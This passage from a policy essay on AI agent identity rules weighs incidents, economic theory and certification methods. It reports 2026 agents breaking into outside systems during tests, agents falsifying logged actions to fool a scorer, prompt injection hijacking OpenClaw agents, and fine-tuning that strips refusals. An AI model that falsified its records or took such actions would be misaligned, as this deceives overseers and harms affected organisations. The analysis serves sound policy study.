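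An identifier would not have helped the two organisations that Anthropic contacted, because they weren't looking for an intruder. They learned of the break-ins because Anthropic had kept transcripts and read them. Someone who runs an agent at home may keep no logs, and no provider can search any she does keep. An identifier would therefore help more in tracing her agent than in tracing one that a provider hosts. That is a fair reason to ask more of people who run their own agents, although requiring them to keep logs might work better than requiring an identifier.

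Even a correct name would not have settled who was to blame. Irregular, a testing company, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents, and in each of them a mistake had left the model with internet access. CTV News reported that Meta attributed its incident to an error by Irregular. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, but said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and had deliberately given it internet access. An identifier would have led to Anthropic if it named the developer, or to the British government if it named the deployer.

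Still, outsiders can at least question a developer once they know who it is. In the month Meta disclosed its incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to the company about the safety failures behind it. The developer behind the Hugging Face intrusion was not identified until 21 July, so nobody could send it a similar letter before then.

None of these incidents involved a small firm or a hobbyist with an open-weight model, but that is weak evidence about who is safer. The public knows about most of them only because the organisations running the tests looked for problems and disclosed what they found. A hobbyist might never find out that her agent had broken into a system, and a criminal would not disclose it.

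### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea once made traceability compulsory nationally for people who commented online. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day had to verify the identity of anyone who posted. The rule covered 37 sites at first, and 153 after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily visitors in 2009. Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, explain that most sites still showed nicknames. The sites kept users' real identities and the authorities could ask for them, much as Hadfield and colleagues propose for agents. A person convicted of online libel faced up to three years in prison.

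Cho and Kim studied political discussion on two sites that the rule covered, one that used nicknames and one that had always displayed real names. They counted posts that contained any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions, before and after the rule took effect, and compared the results with the same months of the previous year. The share of aggressive posts fell on the nickname site and did not change on the real-name site, as one would expect if the loss of anonymity caused the drop. But the drop came from people who posted often, while occasional posters behaved much as before.

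The Korean regulator's own study was less encouraging, finding that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). The two results may be compatible, since a word count on one political forum measures something narrower than malice across many sites. Poynter also quotes the researchers' conclusion that the rule had no significant effect on how any particular user behaved. If so, part of the improvement may have come from a change in who was posting rather than from deterrence.

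The rule also gave websites a reason to hold data that thieves wanted. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up before 2007, so the rule was only partly to blame.

Foreign sites largely escaped Korea's identity verification rule. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) records that Facebook and Twitter were exempt, while Cyworld and the Korean portals Naver and Daum had to comply. According to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), YouTube was also supposed to comply, but in 2009 it disabled uploads for users whose country setting was Korea and treated the rule as no longer applying to it.

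On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down. Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that all eight judges agreed the rule discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. CYRILLA's case summary, *Identity Verification System on Internet*, adds that the court accepted the aim of preventing illegal acts but thought less restrictive measures could achieve it. A message on a mailing list of the internet body ICANN, *South Korean Constitutional Court declares Internet "Real Name Policy as Unconstitutional"*, quotes Korean press reports that the court also reasoned that illegal posts had not fallen sharply and that users were fleeing to overseas websites, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage. In 2022, however, the court upheld identity checks on the message boards of public institutions by five votes to four, as Choi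 reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

The free-speech objection hardly applies to an agent that buys paper, though it would apply to one that posts opinions. The flight to foreign sites is more relevant, because an operator who doesn't want to identify an agent can send it to shops abroad more easily than a Korean could persuade her friends to leave Cyworld. The rule's effect on competition is also a reason to be wary of simple predictions. It applied only to large sites, so it spared small Korean ones, but it gave an advantage to even larger foreign companies.

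### How identity can make things less safe

A shop that checks credentials may relax its other checks, and the Hugging Face case suggests that this could do serious harm. A site that trusted every agent from a well-known AI company would have had no reason to suspect OpenAI's. The worst confirmed agent break-ins of 2026 came from the kind of company that could most easily get a credential.

Credentials also become more valuable to thieves as more sites demand them. If most shops refuse unidentified agents, a thief can use a stolen credential to get an agent into most of them, and the credential's owner is the first to be blamed. OpenAI's agents found fourteen Hugging Face user credentials in one public dataset. A large provider can employ people to watch for misuse and replace stolen credentials, but a hobbyist may not learn of the theft until a shop accuses her of fraud.

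A registry of agents would also be a tempting target for attackers. Hadfield and colleagues compare agent IDs to passports, which link to records of a person's movements and actions, and warn that centralised registries increase the risk of exposure. An attacker who copied the registry might learn which companies use agents to negotiate with suppliers, or which shops a person's agent visits. One who could also alter entries could make one deployer's agents appear to belong to another.

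The logs behind an identifier may be wrong as well. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The falsifications were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, not human investigators. But a court that used an agent's own log to decide who was at fault would also risk relying on falsified entries.

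Excluding open-weight deployers can also weaken defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. An identity rule for agents that deal with outsiders would not have stopped this analysis, which ran inside the company. But a rule that made open-weight agents much less useful elsewhere could leave fewer people with the skills and equipment to run one like it.

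### The missing measurements

The published case for agent identity relies on reasoning and on comparisons with passports, licence plates and aircraft, and includes no estimate of how much harm identifiers would prevent. The incidents of 2026 can't be used to estimate this, because they came from security tests in which developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Ordinary agents that buy things or send messages may fail in different ways.

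A useful estimate should separate harm by type of operator. If most losses come from honest mistakes, a contact address might prevent much of the damage without excluding anyone. If most come from criminals, the benefit depends on how many of them a refusal would stop and how many would steal a credential instead. The nearest evidence comes from older systems such as caller authentication, and from Google's claims about malware from unidentified app developers. That evidence mostly concerns people who were trying to deceive.

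The limited experiments that Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 could provide some of the missing evidence. A large marketplace could slow unidentified agents for a random half of its sellers. After a few months, it could compare fraud losses between the two halves and count how many honest deployers had got a credential and how many had given up.

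## When does a compliance rule favour large firms, and when does it help small ones?

A compliance rule favours large firms when it costs every firm about the same, because large firms can spread the cost over more users. It can help small firms if their main problem is that people don't know whether to trust them. An identity requirement for agents could have both effects.

### What a fixed cost does

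Suppose that registering an agent, keeping its records and dealing with auditors costs any deployer $50,000 a year. That is half a cent per user for a provider with 10 million users, and $100 per user for a deployer with 500. If each user brings in $60 a year after all other costs, the small deployer makes $30,000 a year without the rule and loses $20,000 with it. A deployer needs at least 834 users to cover the cost.

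This minimum size falls in proportion to the cost. At $5,000 a year it is 84 users, and at $500 it is nine. If credentials are free and automatic, as some website certificates are, it almost disappears. Costs proportional to the number of users give neither firm an advantage. An issuer that charged $1 per user would collect $10 million from the provider and $500 from the small deployer. Bond premiums may fall somewhere between fixed and per-user costs.

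The minimum number of users also depends on what each will pay. A deployer that earns $300 per user from a specialised agent for dentists needs only 167 users. The rule is therefore hardest on small deployers with cheap, general-purpose agents, which compete most directly with the large providers. New firms must also pay the compliance cost before they have any users. A hobbyist is her agent's only user, so the agent would have to be worth the whole cost to her.

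### What an unknown deployer gains

The deployer in this example earns $30,000 only if every site admits its agent. If 60% of sites refuse the agent because they have never heard of the firm, and income falls in proportion, the deployer earns $12,000. If proof of identity then raised the share of sites that admit the agent from 40% to 90%, income would rise to $27,000. The requirement would therefore help this deployer only if it cost less than the $15,000 gain.

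At $50,000 a year, a deployer would need at least 1,667 users to be better off than before the rule. With between 926 and 1,666 users, it would stay in business but earn less than it used to. The large provider gains little from proving its identity because most sites already admit its agents.

If sites already checked credentials, the deployer would buy one for less than $15,000 without any law. A mandate helps only if sites won't build the checks until most agents carry credentials. But it may also lead sites to refuse every agent without one. The deployer would then pay up to $27,000 for a credential, because it would otherwise earn nothing. Its income would be only $15,000 higher than before the mandate, so paying more than that would leave it worse off. A regulator who counted the deployers that had bought credentials could easily overestimate how many had benefited.

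### Hidden quality and minimum standards

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how sellers of good products can lose out because buyers can't recognise quality. People who can't tell a sound used car from a bad one will offer only the price of an average car. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and the price falls again.

A shop has a similar problem with unknown agents, although it usually chooses whether to admit them rather than what price to offer. Suppose an honest agent's visit earns the shop $2 on average and a bad agent's visit costs it $10. Admitting unknown agents pays only if fewer than one in six are bad. If one in five is bad, the shop does better to refuse them all, including the four in five that are honest. It still admits agents from well-known providers, because it can judge them by the provider's record. Some honest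 deployers may then give up, which would make the remaining unknown agents worse on average.

Proof of identity lets a shop keep a record under a name that the deployer cannot easily change, so an honest newcomer can earn trust without first becoming well known. The proof alone doesn't show which agents are good.

A government could go further and set a minimum standard. Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) found that such standards improve some, but not all, markets where buyers cannot judge quality. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of his model, they are more likely to help where good quality is cheap to provide. Even then, certification would probably work better than licensing, because uncertified sellers could still trade. Shops could see which agents are certified and still choose to admit the others. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission,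 agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. He also showed that some of Leland's stronger conclusions fail under different assumptions about what suppliers give up by staying in the market.

*Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2017) is more critical, concluding that licences and certificates leave customers worse off. In its model, customers already pay less for a service because the provider might be a charlatan, someone who knows that he lacks the skill he is selling. When a licence or certificate drives out the charlatans, the price rises to reflect the better chance of getting a skilled provider, which cancels out the benefit to customers. The remaining providers also face less competition, which raises the price further. The model assumes a fixed number of skilled people, whereas in Leland's model higher prices attract better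 sellers.

Leland's assumption seems closer to the market for agents. A deployer with a good agent can serve more users by renting more computers, and one with a poor agent can improve it. Berk and van Binsbergen also count only the welfare of providers and their customers, but a bad agent can harm a shop that never hired it and never got a discount for the risk. Their warning about competition still matters if the price of a certificate also excludes good small deployers.

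### Why a large provider might want the rule

Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Its firms have to meet the standard too, so it isn't obvious what they gain. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives one explanation. In its model, a dominant firm competes with many small ones. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they sell less at any given price, and the dominant firm can charge more. The dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. One example in the paper is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

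The strategy pays if the dominant firm's price can rise by more than its own average cost. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, their model gives the price rise as:

price rise = c ÷ (1 + d ÷ (f × s))

Here c is the increase in a small firm's cost of serving one more user, and f is the small firms' combined share of the market. The elasticity d measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and the elasticity s measures how strongly small firms expand. If d is 1, s is 2 and small firms have half the market, the price rises by half of c. A rule that costs small firms $10 per user then raises the price by $5, so the large provider profits if the rule costs it less than $5 per user. If small firms have only 5% of the market, the same $10 rule raises the price by 91 cents. A provider that already has nearly all the customers therefore has little to gain from raising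 small firms' costs.

This formula doesn't cover an annual fee, which leaves the cost of serving one more user unchanged. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, show that a firm can profit from raising everyone's fixed costs, even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more. Suppose, with invented figures that fit a standard model of competition, that three equal providers each make $9 million a year before fixed costs of $6 million, so each keeps $3 million. If there were only two, each would make $16 million before fixed costs. A rule that raises the fixed cost to $9 million would eliminate all three providers' profits, so one leaves the market. The remaining two then keep $7 million each, up from $3 million.

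A large provider would gain little by driving out a hobbyist, since her one agent hardly affects anyone's sales. It has more reason to fear a growing firm that might one day have millions of users, but such a firm can probably afford a $50,000 fee. To use identity rules against such firms, large providers would therefore need much more expensive ones, such as rules that require separate audits for every platform or every new version of an agent.

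They would also need a government or standards body to impose those rules. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. In his account, an industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. It often prefers this to a cash subsidy, which it would have to share with every newcomer. He notes that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

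A retrospective in ProMarket praises the article but says it overclaims. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view that even rules that do some good can hold back small competitors. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the industry.

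Stigler's own evidence includes a case in which politics favoured small firms. In 1959 the US government let the smallest oil refineries import 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. Small deployers might also win an exemption from an identity law if enough of them lobbied for it.

The AI AGENT Act bans using customers' data for advertising, so it does not look like a rule that large providers obtained for themselves. Large providers may have more influence later, when certification bodies write the detailed standards and few outsiders are paying attention.

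Which of these theories fits best depends on facts that nobody has measured for agents. A small deployer is more likely to gain from a requirement if:

- sites refuse its agent because they don't know who runs it, and not because they want to protect a shopping assistant of their own;
- the credential, or the record that builds up under it, helps sites predict how the agent will behave;
- the extra business is worth more than the credential costs;
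- its competitors don't control the standard.

### A model of certified agents

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model certification for agents that work inside a user's account on a platform, such as an online marketplace. The user, the agent company and the platform each invest in making the agent useful there. The agent company, for example, adapts its software to the marketplace. The three parties bargain over how to share the proceeds only after they have made these investments.

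If the platform can block agents whenever it likes, it can wait until the user and the agent company have invested and then demand a larger share of the gains. They expect this and invest less, which economists call hold-up. Giving users the right to bring any agent they like reduces hold-up but creates a safety problem, because part of the harm from a careless agent falls on the platform and third parties, so the agent company spends too little on preventing it.

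Certification is meant to deal with both problems. A regulator or certifier announces the highest risk it will accept, and the platform can no longer refuse an agent that meets this standard simply because it is automated, though it may still keep out those that don't. In the model, risk falls as the agent company invests more, so the standard effectively sets a minimum investment. A lax standard does little for safety, but if the standard is too strict, the agent company doesn't seek certification and the platform keeps its veto.

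In the main simulation, the agent company invests 1.01 units when the platform decides, 1.08 when the user decides and 1.96 under the best certification standard. Welfare falls short of the ideal outcome by 19.5% when the platform decides and by 9.5% under certification. But certification beats both alternatives in only about 17% of the range of standards tested. The best standard is also stricter than the agent company would choose on its own, so Zhang and Xu suggest that meeting it may require subsidies or lower access fees.

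The inputs are meant to illustrate how the model works, not to estimate any real market. Some of the results are also inconsistent. Putting the reported output, risk and investments for the ideal outcome into the paper's welfare formula gives about 6.5, but the paper reports 10.9. The percentages are therefore less reliable than the reasoning about hold-up.

In another simulation, loosely based on online shopping, certification brings $3.73 billion a year through greater investment and only $0.05 billion directly through lower risk. The dollar figures are again illustrative, but certification in this model seems valuable mainly because it guarantees access. A rule that made deployers pay for certification while leaving platforms free to refuse them would lose most of that value.

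Zhang and Xu's main model has only one agent company, so it cannot show whether large companies would gain at the expense of small ones. In an extension, companies differ in how much it costs them to build a capable, compliant agent. Only those with low enough costs get certified, so certification is weak evidence of honesty. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that certification can become a barrier to entry if the standard is needlessly expensive, opaque or controlled by the platform.

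### Web vendors after the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and gave economists a chance to measure how a compliance rule affects small digital firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. The researchers used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, each time appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors' systems each site connected to.

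One week after the law took effect, the average site had cut the number of vendors it used by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Large vendors lost fewer sites than small ones. Market concentration rose by 17%, from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Among advertising vendors, concentration rose by 25%. When a site that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen by 6%.

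By the end of the year, overall concentration was back to its earlier level, but it was still 6% higher in advertising. Johnson and colleagues caution that they had no proper control group, because the law also affected many sites outside the EU. They visited the sites only once before the deadline, and vendor use had been growing anyway, so they put most weight on the change in the first week. About three-quarters of the fall in vendor use came within days of the deadline, which is hard to explain without the law. They did not observe prices, so they can't tell whether large vendors used their position to charge more. They cite a study by Peukert and colleagues, based on what US users saw, that also found a rise in concentration.

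This result is relevant to agents because the websites' choices drove the change. Sites could reduce their legal risk by dropping vendors, and they mostly dropped small ones. Shops might do the same if a law made them responsible for the agents they admit. A shop might then deal with three well-known providers and refuse everyone else, even deployers with valid credentials, so small deployers would miss out on much of the trust they hoped to gain.

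### Apps after the same law

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and cut the rate of new releases by 47%. In the paper's survey of 650 German app developers, 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of extra costs. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

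Few people had used the apps that disappeared, so their loss may not have mattered much. The fall in new apps may have been more serious, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the value they get from apps.

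A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google, not the law, removed many of the missing apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps. In late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect, Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, a little more than it had lost shortly before.

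This is a strong objection to the figure for apps that disappeared, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. But launches on both stores had begun to fall before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the app market may have been slowing down.

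An identity rule that required only proof of who runs an agent would probably have a smaller effect on new agents. The GDPR also restricted how developers could use data, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. An identity rule would add costs without directly reducing what an agent earns from each customer.

Enforcement of an agent identity rule could be much stricter than it was for web vendors. EU regulators fined nobody in the web-vendor industry until the end of 2020, which may be one reason sites went back to using more vendors within months. A shop's software could, from the first day, refuse every agent that lacks a credential, so small deployers might see no such recovery.

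## Can an agent built on open weights be identified and certified?

A deployer who runs an open-weight model can prove who she is as easily as any other deployer. Proving which model her agent runs is harder. Keeping a certificate for the whole agent is harder still, because she may have to renew it whenever she changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

### Who runs agents on open weights

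*OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. A program called the Gateway stores the user's preferences and manages the agent's connections to services such as email. For each task, the Gateway sends the relevant information to whichever model the user has chosen, and she can switch models with a one-line command. She might use Claude or ChatGPT on the provider's servers, or run a small open-weight model at home, in which case none of her data has to leave her computer.

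Nearly every major Chinese technology company has launched a similar product, according to FitzGerald. Nvidia built its version, NemoClaw, on OpenClaw's framework, added security tools and made its own Nemotron models the default. OpenAI has hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger.

Attackers have also written malicious OpenClaw add-ons that steal users' data, and have hijacked OpenClaw agents by hiding instructions in emails and web pages. OpenClaw's users have to do much of the security work that a large provider does for its customers. A shop therefore has some reason to be more careful with an agent run at home, even if the agent's owner is honest.

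Companies use open weights mainly because they are cheap and easy to customise. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post about a congressional investigation, describes how Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 running each. An identity rule would be little burden for companies of this size.

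Open models are close behind closed ones. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. This is a rough measure of the gap between open and closed models, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The gap is smaller in some areas. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) report that by September an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release.

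An agent doesn't need the last seven months of progress in AI models to buy printer paper. If open-weight agents that do such simple tasks lost customers after an identity rule took effect, the quality of their models would probably not be the reason.

### Naming the deployer

An issuer can sign a credential for a deployer without knowing which model she runs. *AI Identity* points out that current methods authenticate the token or certificate an agent presents, not the weights or instructions behind it. A hobbyist running Qwen can therefore get the same kind of credential as OpenAI.

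A shop selling paper has little need to know which model placed the order. The model's identity matters when a certificate covers only a particular model or a rule bars some models. There are three main ways to show which model is running.

### The deployer's own statement

The deployer can name the model in an agent card or on her website. This is free, but nobody checks it. Publishers describe their models in documents called model cards, and *AI Identity* notes that these give no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

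A company's statement about its model can easily leave out which model it was built on. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, sold a model called Composer 2 as its own. According to Bot Mutiny, Anysphere had built it on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

A statement is worth more to a shop when the deployer signs it under a verified name, because if the statement is false, the shop has evidence against someone it can sue. That is probably enough for most purchases.

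### A fingerprint of the weights

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different hash. A deployer could use it like this:

1. The model's publisher calculates the hash of the weights and posts it online.
2. The hobbyist calculates the hash of the copy she downloaded. If the two match, her copy is identical.
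3. She includes the hash in her agent's credential, and the shop compares it with the publisher's.

Hashing a model's weights file takes a few minutes at most on an ordinary computer. But the correct hash is public, so a deployer could run one model and quote the hash of another. A correct hash therefore doesn't show that the matching file is producing the agent's decisions.

Honest deployers would also often fail the comparison. Many people compress a model to fit on a home computer, and others fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Both change the hash. *AI Identity* describes a proposal to write the hash into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Under that scheme, the hobbyist would need a new identity each time she changed her agent's model.

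Open weights have an advantage here because anyone can download the model and recalculate its hash, whereas outsiders cannot check the hash a provider publishes for a closed model.

### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, the hardware signs a report of the software it is running. *AI Identity* describes processors with a protected area that shields the software inside from everything else on the machine, and even from the machine's owner. A check might go as follows:

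1. The shop sends a random number to the machine that runs the agent.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the software in its protected area, including the weights if the deployer has set it up that way.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the hash and the random number, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The shop checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The random number shows that the report is new.

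The deployer can no longer quote the hash of a model she isn't running, but she needs suitable hardware. Intel and AMD offer the versions designed for large workloads on server processors, so a hobbyist would probably have to rent a machine, whereas a large provider already owns data centres. At an invented price of $2 an hour, renting would cost $730 a year for an hour a day, or $17,520 for continuous use. For the ten-person firm with two hundred offices, continuous use would cost about $88 per office a year.

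Attestation also has weaknesses that more spending would not fix. If OpenClaw's Gateway runs on an attested machine but queries a model hosted elsewhere, the attestation report doesn't cover that model. Someone who keeps the machine at home has more opportunity to tamper with it than a remote attacker does. And shops would have to trust the chip manufacturers, which would gain some control over whose agents could pass.

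*AI Identity* mentions an experimental alternative called SVIP, which uses a signal from a model's internal calculations to show that a specific model produced a specific output. But neither method shows whether the agent is acting for its owner or for someone who has hijacked it.

Deployers who use closed models usually have no such proof either. When the ten-person firm buys access to a provider's model, it takes the provider's word for which model it is using. If shops accept the provider's word but demand attestation from hobbyists, they are relying on the provider's reputation.

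### Certificates that expire with every change

Certification asks more of a deployer, because an assessor has to judge how the agent behaves. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose "autonomy certificates", which state how independently an agent may act. They define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | The user is | What a shopping agent might do |
|---|---|---|
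| 1 | an operator | Suggest products while the user shops |
| 2 | a collaborator | Compare prices while the user chooses the brand |
| 3 | a consultant | Run the search and ask the user for preferences |
| 4 | an approver | Do everything, but ask before paying |
| 5 | an observer | Buy without asking; the user can only watch or switch it off |

To get a certificate, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and a written case, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, then runs its own tests.

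In the test Feng and colleagues suggest, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails too often, the assessor repeats the tasks with a little more human help each time until the agent succeeds. An agent that needs constant supervision could go through five rounds, so the least independent agents could cost the most to assess. Feng and colleagues suggest saving money by starting with the level of help the assessor expects the agent to need.

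A certificate applies to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. Suppose the ten-person firm gets a level 4 certificate for its paper-buying agent, then fine-tunes the model on past orders to teach it which brands each office prefers. The new model might also have learned to treat a regular order as already approved. The assessor can't rule that out without testing the new model, so the firm has to renew the certificate.

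Adding a tool can have the same effect, even if the model doesn't change. If the firm connects its agent to the offices' accounting software, the agent can do new things that may need approval. Feng and colleagues say that renewal means repeating the procedure, perhaps faster if the change is minor. They do not define "minor", and that definition could matter more than the fee to a firm that changes its agent every month.

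OpenClaw would be particularly awkward to certify. A user who switches between three models and four sets of tools could have twelve combinations to certify. *AI Identity* also notes that OpenClaw keeps an agent's lasting values and goals in a text file called SOUL.md. Editing that file takes a minute, but it changes the agent's instructions, which could invalidate the certificate.

A deployer could swap the model and keep presenting the old certificate, and the shop might not notice unless it also checked a hash or an attestation report that covered the prompts and tools. A certificate for a specific model therefore depends on proof of which model is running, and has the same costs and weaknesses as that proof.

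### Who pays for reassessment?

Feng and colleagues do not settle who would pay for assessments. If each assessment cost $10,000 (an invented figure) and a deployer made ten changes a year that each required one, the total would be $100,000 a year. That is $500 for each of the ten-person firm's two hundred offices, but ten cents per subscriber for a provider with a million subscribers.

The fee could also make agents less safe. If fixing a security flaw means paying for another assessment, a small firm may delay the fix or wait until it has several changes to assess together. An assessor could allow urgent fixes to be deployed before testing them, but some might be faulty.

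A publisher such as Alibaba or Nvidia might instead have a model certified once for everyone who downloads it. An assessor could test the original weights and publish its findings with their hash. This could spare thousands of deployers who run the model unchanged from repeating the same work, but it has three limits.

Fine-tuning can remove the behavior that the assessor tested. Bot Mutiny describes a case from the congressional report in which fine-tuning, at an estimated cost of $4,400, cut the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's newest model refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A certificate for the original model would be little evidence of how the altered copy behaves.

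The publisher also doesn't know what the deployer will connect the model to. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from the model's ability, and that the same model can work at any of their five levels of autonomy. A publisher could certify that the model usually refuses to help with fraud, but not that a shopping agent built on it asks the user before paying.

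Finally, a publisher that gives a model away may see no reason to pay for certification. Nvidia has more reason than most because it sells the chips that models run on. It could certify NemoClaw with a standard Nemotron model and a fixed set of tools. Hobbyists who kept that setup unchanged would get a free certificate, but they would give up much of the freedom that drew them to OpenClaw.

An assessor could also certify a limit that holds whatever model the deployer uses. *AI Identity* describes software that checks each action against a written policy before the action reaches an outside service. If such software blocks any purchase over $100 that the user has not approved, the deployer can fine-tune its model without weakening the block. The certificate would not show that the agent chooses well, but it would remain valid after most changes.

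### Five gaps in agent identity

*AI Identity* reviews about 80 sources and finds five problems that no current technology or regulation solves:

- **Intent.** A credential can't show why an agent is acting. An agent hijacked by hidden instructions still passes every check.
- **Delegation.** When one agent passes a task to a second and the second to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the final action.
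- **Integrity.** One credential can serve hundreds of copies of an agent, and a hijacker can use an agent without disturbing its credential.
- **Enforcement.** Honest owners who lack the resources to meet a strict requirement carry on through channels that nobody monitors.
- **Cost.** Nobody has measured what checking identity at every interaction would cost in computing and energy.

Problems of intent and delegation affect closed models as much as open ones, so they are no reason to single out open-weight deployers. Enforcement hurts small deployers most. *AI Identity* argues that systems which refuse every unrecognised agent end up sorting deployers by organisational capacity rather than trustworthiness.

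The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't count how many honest agents such systems turn away. It also cites survey figures that suggest large organisations are less capable than the argument assumes. They reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents, but monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. The survey figures also show that 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys, which make it hard to tell one agent from another. A hobbyist with one agent and one key may keep better track of it than many companies do of theirs.

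### Exclusion by origin

A deployer could pass every identity check and still be shut out because of where her model comes from. On 20 November 2026, two Republican US House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

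The report makes twelve recommendations, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They include:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models;
- a standard for recording where models come from;
- an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI system;
- a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions;
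- systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would cover federal systems and include a narrow waiver process. These recommendations are not law, but the government has already begun to exclude models by origin. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

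Rules for government contractors have moved towards a narrower test. The General Services Administration, which buys for the government, first proposed to ban all AI components from non-US companies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains that the agency replaced the ban with a preference for American models. The revised clause would still exclude core models from companies controlled by adversary governments, but would allow incidental open-source components from abroad (Holland & Knight, 2026).

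A certificate could make such a bar easy to enforce. The assessor would record the original model and its developer in a bill of materials and sign it along with the certificate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) argues for recording a model's origin and lineage this way. An agency's software could then read the entry and refuse every agent whose model came from a listed company. Private shops could do the same by changing one setting, even if no law required it.

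The bar would mainly affect people who disclosed a model's origin. The hash of a fine-tuned model does not reveal which model it came from, so a deployer could rename a Chinese model and leave the entry for its origin blank. Signed records of each training step could show the lineage, but only if everyone who altered the model kept them honestly. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much retraining makes a model American. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson described the company's version of Qwen as "substantially retrained", according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

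There are security reasons for caution. Bot Mutiny mentions independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when requests touched on politically sensitive subjects. Running such a model on an American server keeps the data out of China but doesn't change how the model behaves.

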